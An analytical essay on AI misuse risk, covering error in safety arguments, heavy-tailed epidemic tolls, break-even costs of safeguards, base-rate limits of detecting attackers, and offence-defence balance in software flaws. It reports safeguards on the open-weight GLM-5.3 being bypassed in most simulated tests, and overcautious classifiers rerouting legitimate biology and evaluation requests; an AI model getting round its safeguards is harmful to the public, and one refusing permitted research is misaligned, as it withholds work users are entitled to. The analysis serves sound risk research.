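*X* is the catastrophe, *A* means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

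The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Experts make mistakes even when lives depend on the result. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy.

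Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion for each year that a collider in New York State operated. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger was real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of claims about a newer collider, whose risk one physicist had put below 1 in 10^40.

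The correction can be very large for someone who dismisses the danger from lone actors. If they put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1 in 10 million but admit a 5% chance that Righetti's baseline is right, their overall estimate should be about 1 in 13,000, or about 750 times as high.

The possibility of error makes much less difference to Righetti's own figure. If his argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to about 0.24% if the true rate in that case were 1%, and fall to 0.135% if it were zero. Ord and colleagues accept that their correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities, which an error can hardly make any smaller. The possibility of error is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that the risk is practically zero, but it doesn't justify raising every estimate.

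One remedy is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a model on smaller and more common events. Righetti's baseline rates imply about two and a half attempts a year, most of them unsuccessful. At that rate, the chance of two years passing without an attempt is less than 1%. A reliable count of attempts could therefore test his rates of intent far sooner than a count of epidemics could, although most abandoned projects leave no trace.

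### The case for giving the tail more weight

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when losses have no clear limit. He starts with the difficulty of learning about extremes. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve whose width we have to estimate from limited data. The true curve might be wider than our estimate, so a forecast that allows for this has fatter tails than a bell curve. More data soon improve our knowledge of ordinary outcomes but help little with extremes, because we rarely observe them.

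Weitzman then adds risk aversion. A dollar is worth more to someone who has lost nearly everything, so the value of each dollar saved rises as outcomes get worse. He shows that, under fairly general conditions, this value rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. The expected benefit of saving a little more for the future then has no upper limit. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

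A government can't use an infinite value to set a budget. Weitzman avoided one by assuming a limit based on how much people would give up to reduce the chance of losing civilisation, but nobody knows that amount. In one of his examples, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life would justify giving up about 83% of consumption. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only where fat tails coincide with strong risk aversion. Weitzman did not think governments could use the theorem to decide how much to spend. He included biotechnology and pandemics in a short list of possible catastrophes, but thought climate change was the most worrying because so little is known about its upper limit.

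In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found that epidemic death tolls have an extremely heavy tail, even though they can't exceed the number of people alive. They examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the deaths, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

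In the tail of Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, epidemics at least ten times as deadly are only about four times as rare, compared with 24 times for terrorist attacks. If deaths had no upper limit, such a curve would have an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted it so that no epidemic could kill more people than were alive, and estimated an average of 7 million deaths instead of 4.9 million. They conclude that governments should plan for the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build sea walls for the highest water level rather than the average. They also think it is a mistake to compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which cannot multiply in the same way.

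Their claim about the shape of the tail is less certain than it sounds. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) showed that a lognormal curve, which always has a finite average, fits the same 72 epidemics just as well. Artificial data he generated from that curve also passed the tests for an extremely heavy tail that the real data had passed.

The two papers disagree about the mathematical form of the tail, and a few dozen old and unreliable death tolls aren't enough to settle it. The disagreement matters less for policy than one might expect, because either curve implies that the plain average of past epidemics is too low an estimate. With Corral's fitted values and deaths capped at the world's 2020 population, the lognormal has an average of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the average of the actual record.

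These are natural epidemics, so they show how large an outbreak can become but not how likely anyone is to start one. But they suggest that Righetti's range for deaths, which ends at 10 million, may leave out an important part of the risk. Suppose a deliberate epidemic had a 99% chance of killing 2.5 million people and a 1% chance of killing 500 million. The 1% chance would raise the average death toll from 2.5 million to about 7.5 million.

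### The case for restraint

Anyone can justify almost any expense by imagining a bad enough outcome. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, suggest a way to test such claims without first agreeing on how likely an attack is. They calculate how many attacks there would have to be, without any security, for a security measure to be worth its cost, given the loss from a successful attack and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Readers can then judge whether that number is believable.

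Mueller and Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11. Assuming this extra spending halved the risk, it would break even only if the country would otherwise have suffered 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, or three like September 11 every four years. The public record for the 12 years after September 11 contained 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the country, and they killed 19 people in total. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending increase was probably far too large.

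Their answers depend heavily on the assumed loss. An earlier summary of their work, which Schneier (2011) quotes in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, put the break-even point at 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square bombing of 2010. By 2014 the figure was 300, probably because they now assumed a loss of $500 million per attack instead of $100 million.

The method can also justify large spending. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and there would otherwise be one attack like September 11 every 60 years, which some people might find plausible. Clauset and Woodard's estimates, converted to yearly rates, imply one such attack about every 95 to 340 years worldwide. A $75 billion measure would break even if it halved a 3% yearly risk of a nuclear explosion in central New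 York that cost $5 trillion. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage such an explosion, so their case for restraint depends on that low probability as well as on the method.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. A cautious enough person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but it would make no sense to pay the same amount to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss. Voters who neglect probability may demand expensive protection against a vivid danger, and politicians have little reason to refuse, which may explain why governments overspend.

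The "one percent doctrine" is an extreme example. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, US vice president Dick Cheney said that the government had to respond to even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb as if it were "a certainty".

A 1% chance of such a disaster deserves a serious response. As ABC News' *Who's Counting* observed, a chance of less than 1% is sometimes enough to justify action. But it is a mistake to respond as if the disaster were certain. A 1% chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, which would justify a great deal of intelligence work and diplomacy. Treating the loss as certain would justify spending a hundred times as much, and we would have to treat every other 1% danger the same way, including any that the response created.

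Sunstein thinks people overreact to some small risks and treat others as if they were zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he adds that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that went badly. A danger with no past example is easy to ignore, so the public could spend too little on epidemics before the first deliberate one and too much afterwards. Sunstein also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, when planning for the worst outcome may be sensible. Bioterrorism does not quite fit that exception, because estimates of its probability differ by factors of ten or more but still exclude some claims, such as that an attack is nearly certain every year.

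### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd results when the probabilities are tiny and the losses have no limit. Philosophers illustrate this with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and claims that, if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill a million people. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the number. If your doubt doesn't grow as fast as his numbers, the expected loss from refusing will eventually outweigh the loss of your wallet, and by this reasoning you should hand it over. Anyone willing to name a big enough number could then control what you do.

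*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking even unlikely AI disasters seriously, replies to this objection that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply is only as good as the estimates behind it, but whether the probability is tiny is the right question to ask.

Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same could be said of the mugger, because a stranger who would kill a trillion people if you paid is about as believable as one who would kill them if you didn't.

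A yearly probability near 1 in 1,000 is not a case of Pascal's mugging. People insure their houses against risks of about that size, and no one thinks them irrational. A yearly chance of 0.15% adds up to about 7% over 50 years. The risk also has a known mechanism, since natural epidemics have killed millions and some groups have tried to make biological weapons. Evidence about intent or laboratory skill can change the estimate, whereas the mugger's threat rests only on his word. Even if intent were thirty times rarer than Righetti assumes, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 20,000. That is tens of thousands of times higher than the one in a billion that Ord and colleagues give for a large asteroid impact, a risk that governments already pay to study.

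Some arguments on this subject come close to Pascal's mugging. Someone might defend a costly policy by multiplying a one in a trillion chance of human extinction by all the people who might ever live. The result would depend almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can check. A practical test is to remove the most extreme outcomes from the calculation and see whether the decision changes. If the risk of an epidemic that kills one million people is enough to justify a policy's cost, its supporters don't need to mention extinction.

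### What a safeguard is worth

Mueller and Stewart's method also works for safeguards against AI-assisted attacks, such as better screening of orders for dangerous materials. A safeguard breaks even when its yearly cost equals the harm it prevents:

**break-even cost per year = expected harm per year × share of that harm the safeguard removes**

In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each death at $8.75 million, which puts the added harm at about $105 billion a year. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that harm would break even if it cost $10.5 billion a year.

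The estimate of added deaths varies widely across the plausible range of assumptions. It falls to 1,200 a year if intent is ten times rarer, and to 400 if intent is thirty times rarer. The rates in his main text and appendix differ by roughly a factor of thirty. The estimate rises to about 50,000 a year using the mean of his results instead of the median.

| Assumption | Added deaths a year | Break-even cost if the safeguard removes 1% | 10% | 50% |
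|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent thirty times rarer | 400 | $35 million | $350 million | $1.8 billion |
| Intent ten times rarer | 1,200 | $105 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Righetti's summary | 12,000 | $1.1 billion | $10.5 billion | $53 billion |
| Mean instead of median | 50,000 | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | $219 billion |

A safeguard that removes 10% of the added harm and costs $200 million a year is worth its cost in every row, so people whose estimates of intent differ by a factor of thirty could still agree to pay for it. If it cost $20 billion a year, it would be worth its cost only in the last row, and the decision would depend on which estimate people believed.

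The same calculation can show how much risk AI must add for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the added risk. If an epidemic would kill a million people, the safeguard breaks even when AI adds about 0.11 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. The threshold falls to about 0.011 points if an epidemic would kill 10 million, and rises to about 1.1 points if it would kill 100,000. In Righetti's scenario AI adds 0.85 points, so the safeguard would be worth its cost unless the death toll were near the low end of his range.

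Weitzman's argument implies that a society might reasonably pay more than the break-even cost of a safeguard, as people do when they buy insurance. Mueller and Stewart reply that governments should be roughly neutral about risk, because the same money could save more lives elsewhere. On either view, governments have to weigh a safeguard's benefits against the research it delays and the privacy people lose, as well as its budget.

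It is easy to overestimate the share of harm a safeguard removes. Under the power law for terrorist attacks, a measure that stopped the smallest 90% of attacks in the tail would prevent only about 47% of the deaths. Safeguards also overlap. If one safeguard removes half of a $105 billion annual harm, it is worth about $53 billion a year. A second that removes half of what remains is worth only about $26 billion a year, even if it would have been as effective as the first on its own.

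## When the share of misuse matters and when the number does

Safeguards also burden people who mean no harm, and they are nearly all of a technology's users. Many critics of restrictions therefore say that the proportion of misuse matters more than the possibility of it. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answered that most people don't want to commit it. Critics of AI restrictions often start from the same observation, though Manheim supports some restrictions.

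The claim about proportion can mean that misuse is a tiny share of all use, that a technology does more good than harm, or that well-meaning users outnumber attackers. Any of these can be true when the others are false, though they are easy to mistake for one argument.

### Three arguments about proportion

One argument against restricting a technology is that only a tiny share of its uses are harmful. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to restrict a tool just because somebody could misuse it. People can misuse kitchen knives, cars and chemistry textbooks, so a rule against everything that can be misused would ban nearly everything. A case for restriction needs some estimate of how often misuse happens, how much damage it does, and how much the tool adds to what attackers could already do.

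The share of requests that are misused doesn't show how many are misused. Suppose one request in a million helps someone commit a crime. A service that answers a thousand requests a day would contribute to about one crime every three years, while one that answers a billion a day would contribute to a thousand crimes a day. The share is the same for both services, but the risk to the public depends on how many crimes there are and how bad they are.

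The argument that benefits outweigh harms does take the size of the harm into account. Imagine that a million uses of a tool are worth $10 each, except for one that does harm. If the harm costs $1 million, the tool does about $9 million more good than harm. If it costs $1 billion, the tool does about $990 million more harm than good, although the share of misuse is still one in a million.

Even when the benefits clearly outweigh the harm and a ban would be a mistake, some safeguards can still be worthwhile. Cars do more good than harm, but speed limits are still worth having. In the $1 million case, a filter that prevented half the harm and blocked 10,000 useful answers would save $500,000 and cost $100,000. If it blocked 100,000 useful answers, it would cost twice as much as it saved.

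The number of well-meaning users matters only if some of them use the tool to protect other people. The argument is strongest for software, where someone who finds a flaw can help get it fixed for everybody. If 100 defenders and one attacker are equally skilled and search the same program, a defender will find any given flaw first about 99% of the time. But if the program has 1,000 flaws, the attacker will be first to about ten of them and may need only one. Most well-meaning users do nothing to defend against biological threats. Ten million people who use AI to write emails offer no protection against an epidemic, but a few thousand who use it to develop vaccines might.

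### A falling share and a rising count

The recent record of software flaws shows how misleading an accurate share can be. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers are known to have exploited has stayed near 1.4% this year. If it had also been 1.4% last year, a doubled total would have meant about twice as many exploited flaws:

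2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

2026 so far: 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

The share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year (Bettini, 2026, *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*). The figure for 2026 comes from *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November | Change |
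|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 | +108% |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Exploited as a share of new | 1.8% | 1.4% | down by a quarter |

Attackers had exploited about 500 more flaws than in the whole of the previous year, but the share had fallen, so someone who looked only at the share would think that things had improved. Other counts show the same pattern. In *There's only so much code*, an article from the security group Cisco Talos, Dontje (2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% over a year, while those known to be exploited rose 37%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers, who use a narrower definition, found 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

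Within 2026, the share seems to have stayed nearly constant while the count grew. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, lists 495 newly exploited flaws, or 1.4% of those published. If Cornelißen's figure uses the same definition, VulnCheck added another 868 in the next four and a half months, and the monthly pace more than doubled, from about 80 to about 190. Some of that increase may reflect better detection of attacks.

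The share fell after 2025 largely because researchers published many more flaws. Those flaws existed before anyone found them, and publishing another 50,000 that nobody attacks would halve the share without making anyone safer. The share also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because more than half of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck listed in 2025 had been registered in earlier years. Garrity warns that exploitation is often discovered months or years after a flaw is published, so this year's flaws may add to the count for some time.

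The share of flaws that attackers exploit is useful for judging whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is good evidence that the average AI-found flaw is no worse than the rest, but not evidence about the total harm, which also depends on how many flaws there are and how widely attackers use each one. Greig describes one flaw, discovered by an AI agent, that six separate groups of attackers were using within a week of its publication.

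### Finding one attacker among a million users

The number of attackers may matter more than their share, but their rarity makes them very hard to find. Suppose an AI service has a billion users, of whom 1,000, or one in a million, want to kill. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about a million, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

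Schneier, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, lists the three numbers that such a calculation needs. If *b* is the base rate of attackers, *c* the share of them that the detector catches, and *w* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

**share of flags that are right = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)w)**

When attackers are this rare, the share of flags that are right depends mainly on the base rate and on *w*, the rate of wrong flags. With *w* at 0.1%, only one flag in a thousand would be right even if the detector caught every attacker (*c* = 100%). Reducing *w* to 0.01% would raise that to about one in a hundred.

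One in a million is also a high estimate of the share of people who would seriously try to cause an epidemic. Righetti's estimate for people without a science degree is a hundred times lower, and the lowest estimate in his appendix is a thousand times lower.

| Attackers per billion users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
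| 10 | about 10 | 1 million | about 100,000 |
| 1 | about 1 | 1 million | about 1 million |

The middle row happens to match the ratio in the title of Munk (2017), *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, a literature review on the practical and statistical problems of predicting attacks with algorithms. Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists* reached a far worse ratio because it considered a system that checks events instead of people. If there were a trillion emails, calls and purchases a year and ten real plots, and the system wrongly flagged 1% of events, it would raise a billion false alarms for every plot, and the police would have 27 million leads to investigate every day. Harper (2007) told a US Senate committee that predictive data mining is statistically unlikely to find terrorists, and that its supporters should have to prove otherwise.

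Whether a broad method of flagging people is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. The Week's *The simple math problem that blows apart the NSA's surveillance justifications* does nearly the same sum as the example above, but it goes too far in concluding that such methods are useless against terrorism. If a wrongly flagged user just gets a slightly worse answer, which costs them perhaps $1, the system costs about $1,000 for each attacker it flags. If every flag led to a $1,000 police inquiry, the cost would be about $1 million per attacker, and a million innocent people would be investigated. Paying $1,000 to deny help to someone who wants to kill seems cheap. Paying $1 million might be worth it for a person who is close to killing thousands, but hardly any of those flagged would be.

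A company can also make a larger share of its flags correct by searching a narrower group. Suppose 100,000 of the billion users ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and 500 of the 1,000 attackers are among them. The base rate is then 1 in 200, so the same detector would flag 495 attackers and about 100 other people, and five flags in six would be right. In practice the detector would make more mistakes, because a virologist's questions resemble an attacker's more closely than most people's do. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the group's innocent members, about one flag in 41 would be right, compared with one in a thousand when searching all users. About 20,000 people would be wrongly flagged instead of a million. But the detector would miss the 500 attackers who never ask such questions.

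Errors also add up when a system checks requests rather than people. Anthropic checks every request to its Fable models, including Fable 5.2. If such a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and the errors were independent, someone who made 1,000 harmless requests a year would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Repetition also makes attackers easier to catch. A check that caught 10% of harmful requests would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of an attacker's 30 requests. This is a reason to refuse single requests readily but to wait for a pattern before banning or reporting anyone.

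### Who pays for false alarms

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests, sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

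Most of the questions this unblocked were about everyday health, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The 85% figure measures relief for legitimate users, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes or how many dangerous requests got through.

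A low average share can hide a heavy burden on some legitimate users, just as it can hide serious harm. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the original restrictions for turning away people who work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without rerouting. Both can be right, because the other 5% could be spread evenly across users or concentrated among a few, such as virologists, who probably had nearly all their requests rerouted.

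The restrictions also affected people trying to assess the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their own questions because Anthropic stores all prompts for 30 days. Anthropic notes that the checks on its Opus 5 models cover everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so even users who ask nothing sensitive can trigger them.

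Figures on banned accounts roughly show how often a company acts against its users, but not how many users are dangerous. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. These figures include every kind of violation, such as using the service from an unsupported country. Anthropic publishes a separate figure for its reports of child sexual abuse material (about 15,000), but not for attempts to make weapons. More users, more fake accounts or stricter enforcement could explain the rise in bans as easily as more misuse could.

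Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. About 398,000 people appealed in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, compared with 4% in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). But only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. The total number of mistakes would be 42,000 if all the other bans were correct, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably in between, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

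Verified access is meant to reduce the burden on researchers without giving everyone the same help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended it for AI tools used in biological design, according to Transformer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme with the US government that gives life scientists access to its strongest models and has enrolled its first participants. A company could check the credentials of perhaps 100,000 professionals and keep the strict filter for everyone else, instead of looking for 1,000 attackers among a billion people. If a monitor then wrongly flagged 0.1% of the professionals, the company would have only 100 false alarms to examine.

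Credentials are weak evidence of good intentions, though. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters would have passed almost any such check, and Righetti estimates that intent is thirty times as common among biology PhDs as among people without a science degree. A state with a weapons programme could also use real scientists who hold real jobs. Verification therefore protects mainly against the many people without training, and the company still has to monitor those it lets in. Verification probably also favours researchers at well-known institutions over students, small companies and amateurs, who find it harder to prove who they are.

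Manheim suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of a model's training data. He thinks this would make models very hard to misuse and suspects that it would be worth the loss to some kinds of research. Leaving out the data would avoid false alarms, but legitimate researchers in that field would lose the model's help completely, whatever their credentials.

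### A test by type of harm

Whether the share or the number of misuses should guide policy depends on how large a single loss can be and whether anyone can repair it. The two hypothetical tools below have very different shares of misuse. The comparison uses the same value of a life as Righetti, $8.75 million.

| | Tool that helps with fraud | Tool that helps start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uses that cause harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
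| Loss from each harmful use | $500 | $8.75 trillion (a million deaths) |
| Expected harm per use | 5 cents | 88 cents |
| Harmful cases expected in a trillion uses | 100 million | 0.1 |

If each use of the fraud tool brings 20 cents of benefit, the tool does more good than harm at any scale, because the benefit and the harm grow together. Regulators can measure the share of misuse within weeks and tighten the rules if it rises, and banks can refund many of the victims. A low share is therefore a sound reason for light restrictions, but deciding how many police officers to employ and how much to set aside for refunds still requires the total.

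The epidemic tool's share of misuse is a billion times smaller, yet its expected harm per use is about 17 times as large. With a trillion uses a year, the chance of an epidemic is about 10% a year, so there is a 60% chance that the first five years pass without one. Until the first epidemic, the observed share of catastrophic misuse would be zero. Anyone who waited for that share to rise before acting would be too late to prevent a million deaths. Policy for such a tool therefore has to start from an estimate of the absolute probability, however uncertain, and safeguards have to be in place before the first case.

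Many harms fall between these two. A fake sexual image usually has one victim, so the loss is limited, but nobody can recall the copies once they spread. Even a low share of misuse can harm many people if the tool has enough users, and preventing the images matters more than removing them afterwards. Most software flaws cause losses that companies can recover from, but a flaw in a component that nearly everyone uses can expose them all at once. Dontje gives the example of Log4j, software that almost every organisation had in its systems and most didn't know about. The share of misuse is a reasonable guide to routine flaws, but the absolute chance of a successful attack matters more for software that hospitals and power grids depend on.

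A catastrophic worst case doesn't justify every restriction in the same field. Blocking questions about blood tests does almost nothing to prevent an epidemic, while blocking detailed help with virology may help considerably. Anthropic's August update changed its filter to allow questions about blood tests while still blocking detailed help with virology.

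## Whether protection gets easier too

A tool that helps attackers may also help defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help criminals exploit them and engineers fix them. If both groups have it, the danger can rise or fall, depending on who gains more and who acts sooner.

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The idea comes from military studies, where one common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is of little use, because an invader can go around the end. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the invader has to break through it.

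### When both sides find more flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds *D*, each searching at random. A flaw the defender has found is no longer of use to the attacker. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to be left with:

**usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

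With 100 flaws and equally good searchers, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 6 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 56 | 19 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half, further improvement helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows. Staying ahead of the attacker also limits the danger before that point. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker never has more than about 12 usable flaws out of every 100.

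This pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which missile defence probably can't do. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, then on average five missiles out of ten get through, or 500 out of a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that more interceptors could ever stop every missile, since they would get in each other's way. If they are right, more weapons on both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

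The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *f* of what they find, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *fD* ÷ *N*). When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones if defenders fix everything they found, but about 50 if they fix half. If defenders fix half or less, the attacker's total keeps rising as both sides improve, instead of eventually falling. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence.

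### How long defenders have

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability if they see it before attackers can use it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why there is usually a gap between a capability's discovery and its wider availability. As chips and training methods improve, more people can afford to build a model of any given ability, but the richest developers can build a better one, so they tend to discover new capabilities first. Hypothetically, if the cost of building an equally capable model started at $100 million and fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $1.2 million after four years.

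In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer. She separates policies aimed at the most advanced models, which stay expensive to build, from policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Restricting a fixed ability gets harder every year because the ability gets cheaper. Toner would therefore use the buffer to strengthen society's defences, and would lengthen it by modestly delaying the spread of new capabilities and forecasting them earlier.

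The time at risk is roughly:

**years exposed = years needed to build defences − years of warning**

Suppose defences against an epidemic take five years to build, and there is one year of warning before the tool is widely available. At the 1% yearly chance in Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of an epidemic during the four exposed years is 3.9%. Delaying the tool by another year reduces that to 3.0%, and so does finishing the defences a year sooner. But the delay reduces the risk only if people are already building the defences. If nobody starts until the tool is widely available, the delay only postpones the five exposed years.

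Open-weight models can end the buffer abruptly, because people can download the ability instead of paying to train it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build working attacks on them. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, at first for trusted partners only, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Anyone could download it by early September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

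Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano's simulated tests. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. However, a US government testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

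Running such a model also gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. The five-month lag is one case in one field, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic tried to use the buffer by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues credit the programme with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

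Finding flaws went much faster than fixing them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws as it stood on November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger contained 5,276 distinct, confirmed flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to the software's maintainers and had yet to report 193. Only 217, or 4%, were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

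These figures make the programme look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report, or about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic says it had reported. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which could be a large share of the benefit. Many reports may also have been recent, since more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after September 8. VulnCheck isn't a disinterested critic either, since it sells data on software flaws.

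Even 12% is far below the 50% defenders would need in the adjusted model. An attacker who found 90 of 100 flaws would still have about 80 usable ones. The share may rise as maintainers catch up, but most of the known flaws in open-source software were probably still unfixed when GLM-5.3 became available to everyone.

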